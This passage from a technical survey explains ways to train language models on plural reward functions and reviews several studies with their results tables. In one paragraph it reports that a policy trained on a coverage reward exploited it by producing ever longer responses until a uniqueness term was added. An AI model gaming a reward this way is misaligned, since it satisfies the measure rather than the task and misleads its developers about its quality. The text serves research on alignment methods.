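Developers have at least four other ways to use a plural reward, and each serves a different form of pluralism.

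| Use of the reward | What users receive | Form of pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| Train one policy per reward function | A response from one of several policies | Distributional if the system picks the policy at random by weight, steerable if the user picks |
| Train one policy that takes a profile as input | A response suited to the profile | Steerable |
| Reward each response for covering several views | One response that sets out the range | Overton |
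| Alternate between rewards when selecting training data | Different responses on different occasions | Distributional |

### One policy for each reward

If developers train a separate policy on each of the three reward functions, two will almost always recommend broad expansion and the third will almost always recommend exemptions. Picking one policy at random for each conversation gives a two-to-one split. The exaggeration no longer distorts this split, because it happens within each policy and doesn't change how often each one is picked.

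The drawback is having to train and store many models. *Rewarded soups* (2023) reduces the number by training one policy per reward, then averaging the policies' internal weights in whatever proportions a user wants. Two trained policies can then provide a range of trade-offs between clean air and access. The evidence that the averaged model works well is mainly empirical, with a theoretical guarantee only for rewards of a simple quadratic form. The averaged model is also a compromise, so it suits a resident who wants some of both but does not reproduce a population that is split between them.

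*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy for each user without knowing who supplied which preference. Its method, P3L, was designed for robots and other simulated agents. P3L converts each recorded sequence of actions into a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected sequence's list from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user's answers to some comparisons determine how much weight each direction gets in that user's reward, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy on that reward.

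The hardest test was a simulated kitchen in which each of four users wanted a robot arm to do a different job, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. Kalra and colleagues compared P3L with a single reward model and with VPL, which infers a vector of preferences for each person. They also tested a version of P3L that used annotators' identities.

| Method | Preferences predicted correctly | Task success |
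|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 55% | 0% |
| VPL | 52% | 10% |
| P3L, anonymous data | 72% | 5% |
| P3L, with identities | 78% | 66% |

The two versions of P3L differed by 6 points in accuracy but by 61 points in task success. VPL predicted preferences barely better than chance, yet its policies succeeded slightly more often than those from anonymous P3L. This small difference means little because results varied so much between runs. A reward that usually picks the better of two recorded attempts may still fail to guide a robot through all the steps of a task.

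Accuracy tracked policy performance more closely in a simpler task, where an arm had to reach one of four targets. Both versions of P3L predicted about 93% of preferences, compared with 55% for the single reward model, and their policies earned 29 and 32 points, against 17. So feedback without user identities can be enough to produce steerable policies, at least for simulated users who each want one clearly defined thing. Residents who want several things at once and describe them in words would be a harder test.

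### One policy that reads a profile

Developers can't train a separate policy for each of an assistant's millions of users, but they can give one policy the user's profile along with the prompt and train it with a reward that depends on the same profile. The formula then applies to each profile separately, so a small τ helps if the ranking is right. For example, a resident who asks for access to come first should get that priority every time, not 60% of the time.

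If the ranking is wrong, training magnifies the error. In the earlier example, the default favours broad expansion by 1 point, and the statement "put access for residents first" narrows that lead to 0.2. With equal starting probabilities and a τ of 0.1, the policy still recommends broad expansion 88% of the time to a resident who asked for the opposite. The resident would hardly notice that the statement had removed most of the lead.

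*P-GenRM* (2026) tests this approach by using a personalised generative reward model to train policies from Llama 3.1 8B, once with GRPO and once with DPO. Each policy received a user's past preferences in its prompt, and three language models rated how well its responses suited that user on a scale from 1 to 5. The users did not rate the responses, so the three judges may have shared the reward model's errors about what those users preferred.

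Another option is to leave the policy unchanged and guide its writing by using the reward model to score possible next words. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) argues that limited computing power makes this the practical choice for personalisation. The reward model must score unfinished sentences, although most tests use complete responses. The study found that ordinary accuracy was a very poor predictor of which reward models would work in this role.

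### Rewarding a response for covering several views

Overton pluralism avoids the exaggeration in another way, by putting the disagreement inside a single response. If the highest-scoring response sets out all three positions on car-free streets, a policy trained to give that response every time still presents all three.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, built a reward of this kind. They adapted ValuePrism, the dataset behind Kaleido, so that each situation had at least five distinct perspectives. The policy writes a list of perspectives followed by a summary, and its reward has three parts:

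- up to 1.5 for coverage, the share of the dataset's perspectives that the list includes
- up to 0.3 for uniqueness, the share of the listed perspectives that are not near-copies of each other
- up to 0.2 for following the format

A small language model measures how similar each listed perspective is to each reference. A perspective and a reference match only if they are each other's closest match and similar enough, and each can be matched only once. This rule prevents several versions of one argument from all matching the same reference. Without it, the trained model's score on situations with five perspectives dropped from 54.6 to 39.4.

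Fu and colleagues trained the policies with GRPO and compared them with models that, unlike the trained ones, were explicitly asked for several perspectives. The first column of results shows the average probability, as a percentage, that a response to a held-out situation from the adapted dataset expressed a reference perspective. The second shows scores on OP-Bench, an outside benchmark of social and political questions. Higher numbers mean better coverage in both columns.

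| Model | Adapted ValuePrism | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training helped on both tests, but much less on OP-Bench, the outside test, particularly for the smaller model. Both trained models beat GPT-5.4 on the adapted dataset, but neither did on OP-Bench. They had probably learned to cover more views, but also to phrase them as ValuePrism does. GPT-4 wrote ValuePrism's perspectives, so a high score doesn't show that the people who hold a view would recognise the model's account of it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

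Without the uniqueness reward, the model exploited the coverage reward by producing longer and longer responses during training, because a longer list had more chances to match a reference. Adding the uniqueness reward stabilised response length and slightly increased coverage. But giving uniqueness the same weight as coverage reduced the score on five-perspective situations from 54.6 to 43.7.

The reward counts every perspective equally, so a response gains as much for covering a view that 2% of residents hold as for covering one that 60% hold. This suits Overton pluralism, but the reward doesn't measure whether a response treats each view fairly, since a single grudging sentence can count as coverage.

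### Mixing rewards when selecting training data

Developers increasingly train models on text that earlier models wrote, keeping only the examples that a reward model scores highly. Repeating this with one reward eventually leaves a narrow set of outputs. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied selection that switches randomly between two rewards. In each round, the model generates a pool of candidates. Each selection uses the first reward with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, and a candidate's chance of being picked rises with its score. The model then trains on the selected examples before the next round.

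They proved that, under certain conditions, the outputs settle into two groups, one favoured by each reward. The share a of the first group eventually lies between two limits:

(q − κ) / (1 − κ) ≤ a ≤ q / (1 − κ)

Here κ is roughly e^(−gap), where the gap is how far each reward scores the other's favourites below its own, assumed for simplicity to be the same for both. Suppose the system uses one reward, which favours broad expansion, 60% of the time and another, which favours current access, 40% of the time. With a gap of 3 points, the share of outputs favouring expansion must end up between 58% and 63%. With a gap of 1 point, the limits are 37% and 95%. If the model can produce only these two responses, the share settles at about 61% in the first case and 72% in the second, so close preferences again give the majority more than its 60%.

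The proof assumes very large pools of candidates, retraining that copies the selected data perfectly, and a starting model that already produces some outputs of both kinds. It also assumes that all other outputs become less common in every round, which can eliminate a compromise. With the 3-point gap, for example, each reward might give its favourite a score of 3, the other's favourite 0, and expansion with exemptions 2. Once the two favourites have reached their final shares, any remaining support for exemptions shrinks by about 30% per round, although its average score of 2 is higher than either favourite's. If both rewards gave exemptions 2.5, that support would grow and the assumption would fail.

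Falahati and colleagues describe the final mixture as a fair bargain because it maximises a weighted product of the two sides' gains, a standard solution in bargaining theory. However, their proof considers only mixtures of the two sides' favourites, so it doesn't show that the result is better than a compromise both sides could accept.

Their experiments support the claim that mixing rewards preserves variety, but not always in proportion to q. In a simple simulation with two clusters of points, the final shares closely followed q. In an experiment with an image generator, each reward favoured a different class of picture, such as aeroplanes. When the rewards had equal weight, the entropy of the classes (a measure of variety) was 1.10, compared with 0.03 for a single reward. But when one reward had a weight of 30%, the class it favoured practically disappeared from the output. The entropy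 was only 0.04, which means that over 99% of the pictures belonged to one class.

The test closest to ordinary alignment used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, with one reward for helpfulness and one for safety. Over 30 rounds of selection and retraining, using either reward alone made the model worse on the other, while using both equally kept it competitive on each. The model trained on both also repeated itself less, with about 60% of its two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47% to 49% for the others. However, a single response can be both helpful and safe, so a model can do well on this test by finding such responses, without preserving two incompatible views.

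### Keeping disagreement in the training data

The choices developers make when they turn ratings into training data also influence how plural a policy is. Ali, Zhao and colleagues measured the effects of several of these choices in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI, 2026). They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. About three people rated each response, and they disagreed 85% of the time.

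Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses for toxicity, and its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
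| Take one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information about safety. Training only on unanimous cases did poorly, but those cases were rare, so the result may be due to a lack of data. Dataset size can't easily explain why averaging beat majority voting, since both leave one rating per response. But averaging removes the record of who disagreed, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. The benefit may therefore come mostly from preserving how strongly people objected. If two people rate a response 2 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3, so only the average reflects the objection. In a separate comparison, training with five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than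 training with yes-or-no ratings, which supports this reading.

Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods made the models safer, although their title mentions trade-offs between safety and inclusivity. The clearest trade-off they measured was between reducing toxicity and improving emotional awareness. Training on toxicity alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, while training on both reduced it by only 0.159. The combined training did not improve emotional awareness significantly more than training on toxicity alone.

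Safety and inclusion may also conflict over whose ratings to use. Men rated the same responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings produced slightly more toxic responses, by 0.035. Models trained on the ratings of liberal and White participants scored about 0.05 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on the ratings of conservative and Black participants. Each group's feedback changed the policy, but GPT-4o-mini judged every model by the same standard, so the scores don't show which model each group would have preferred. If groups differ on what counts as toxic, a judge whose standard matches only some groups' views may rate a model as less safe when it is trained on feedback from more of them.

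The study also can't show whether any policy expressed the disagreement in its training data, because Ali and colleagues always took each model's most likely response. Under that method, a policy that favours A 60% of the time looks the same as one that favours it 98% of the time.

### Testing the policy itself

Suppose two developers use the same reward model, one with a τ of 1 and the other with a τ of 0.1. Every test of the reward model gives them identical results, but when two answers start out equally likely, the first developer's assistant splits 60–40 between them and the second's splits 98–2. Such tests also leave out the starting model, the way developers combine scores and the training algorithm. When Ali and colleagues trained models on the same ratings with two different algorithms, toxicity fell by 0.159 with DPO and by 0.020 with GRPO.

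Tests of reward models can still help rule out bad candidates, as CARB's link with later cultural performance suggests. For personal preferences, the link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of its policy was much weaker, a mismatch that Ma and colleagues call the "proxy gap". Even when a reward model recognises a value, its policy may not apply that value in ordinary tasks, just as a model can judge moral questions well and still act badly.

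Developers therefore need to test the trained assistant, and the test depends on the kind of pluralism they want. For distributional pluralism, they could ask about car-free streets 200 times, at the sampling settings users will get, and compare the share of each answer with its share among residents. With 200 answers, a true share of 60% would usually be measured as between 53% and 67%, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 98%. For steerable pluralism, they would repeat the question with opposing profiles and count how often the recommendation follows the stated priority. For Overton pluralism, they could show each reply to residents who hold the positions it describes and ask whether it states their view as they would.
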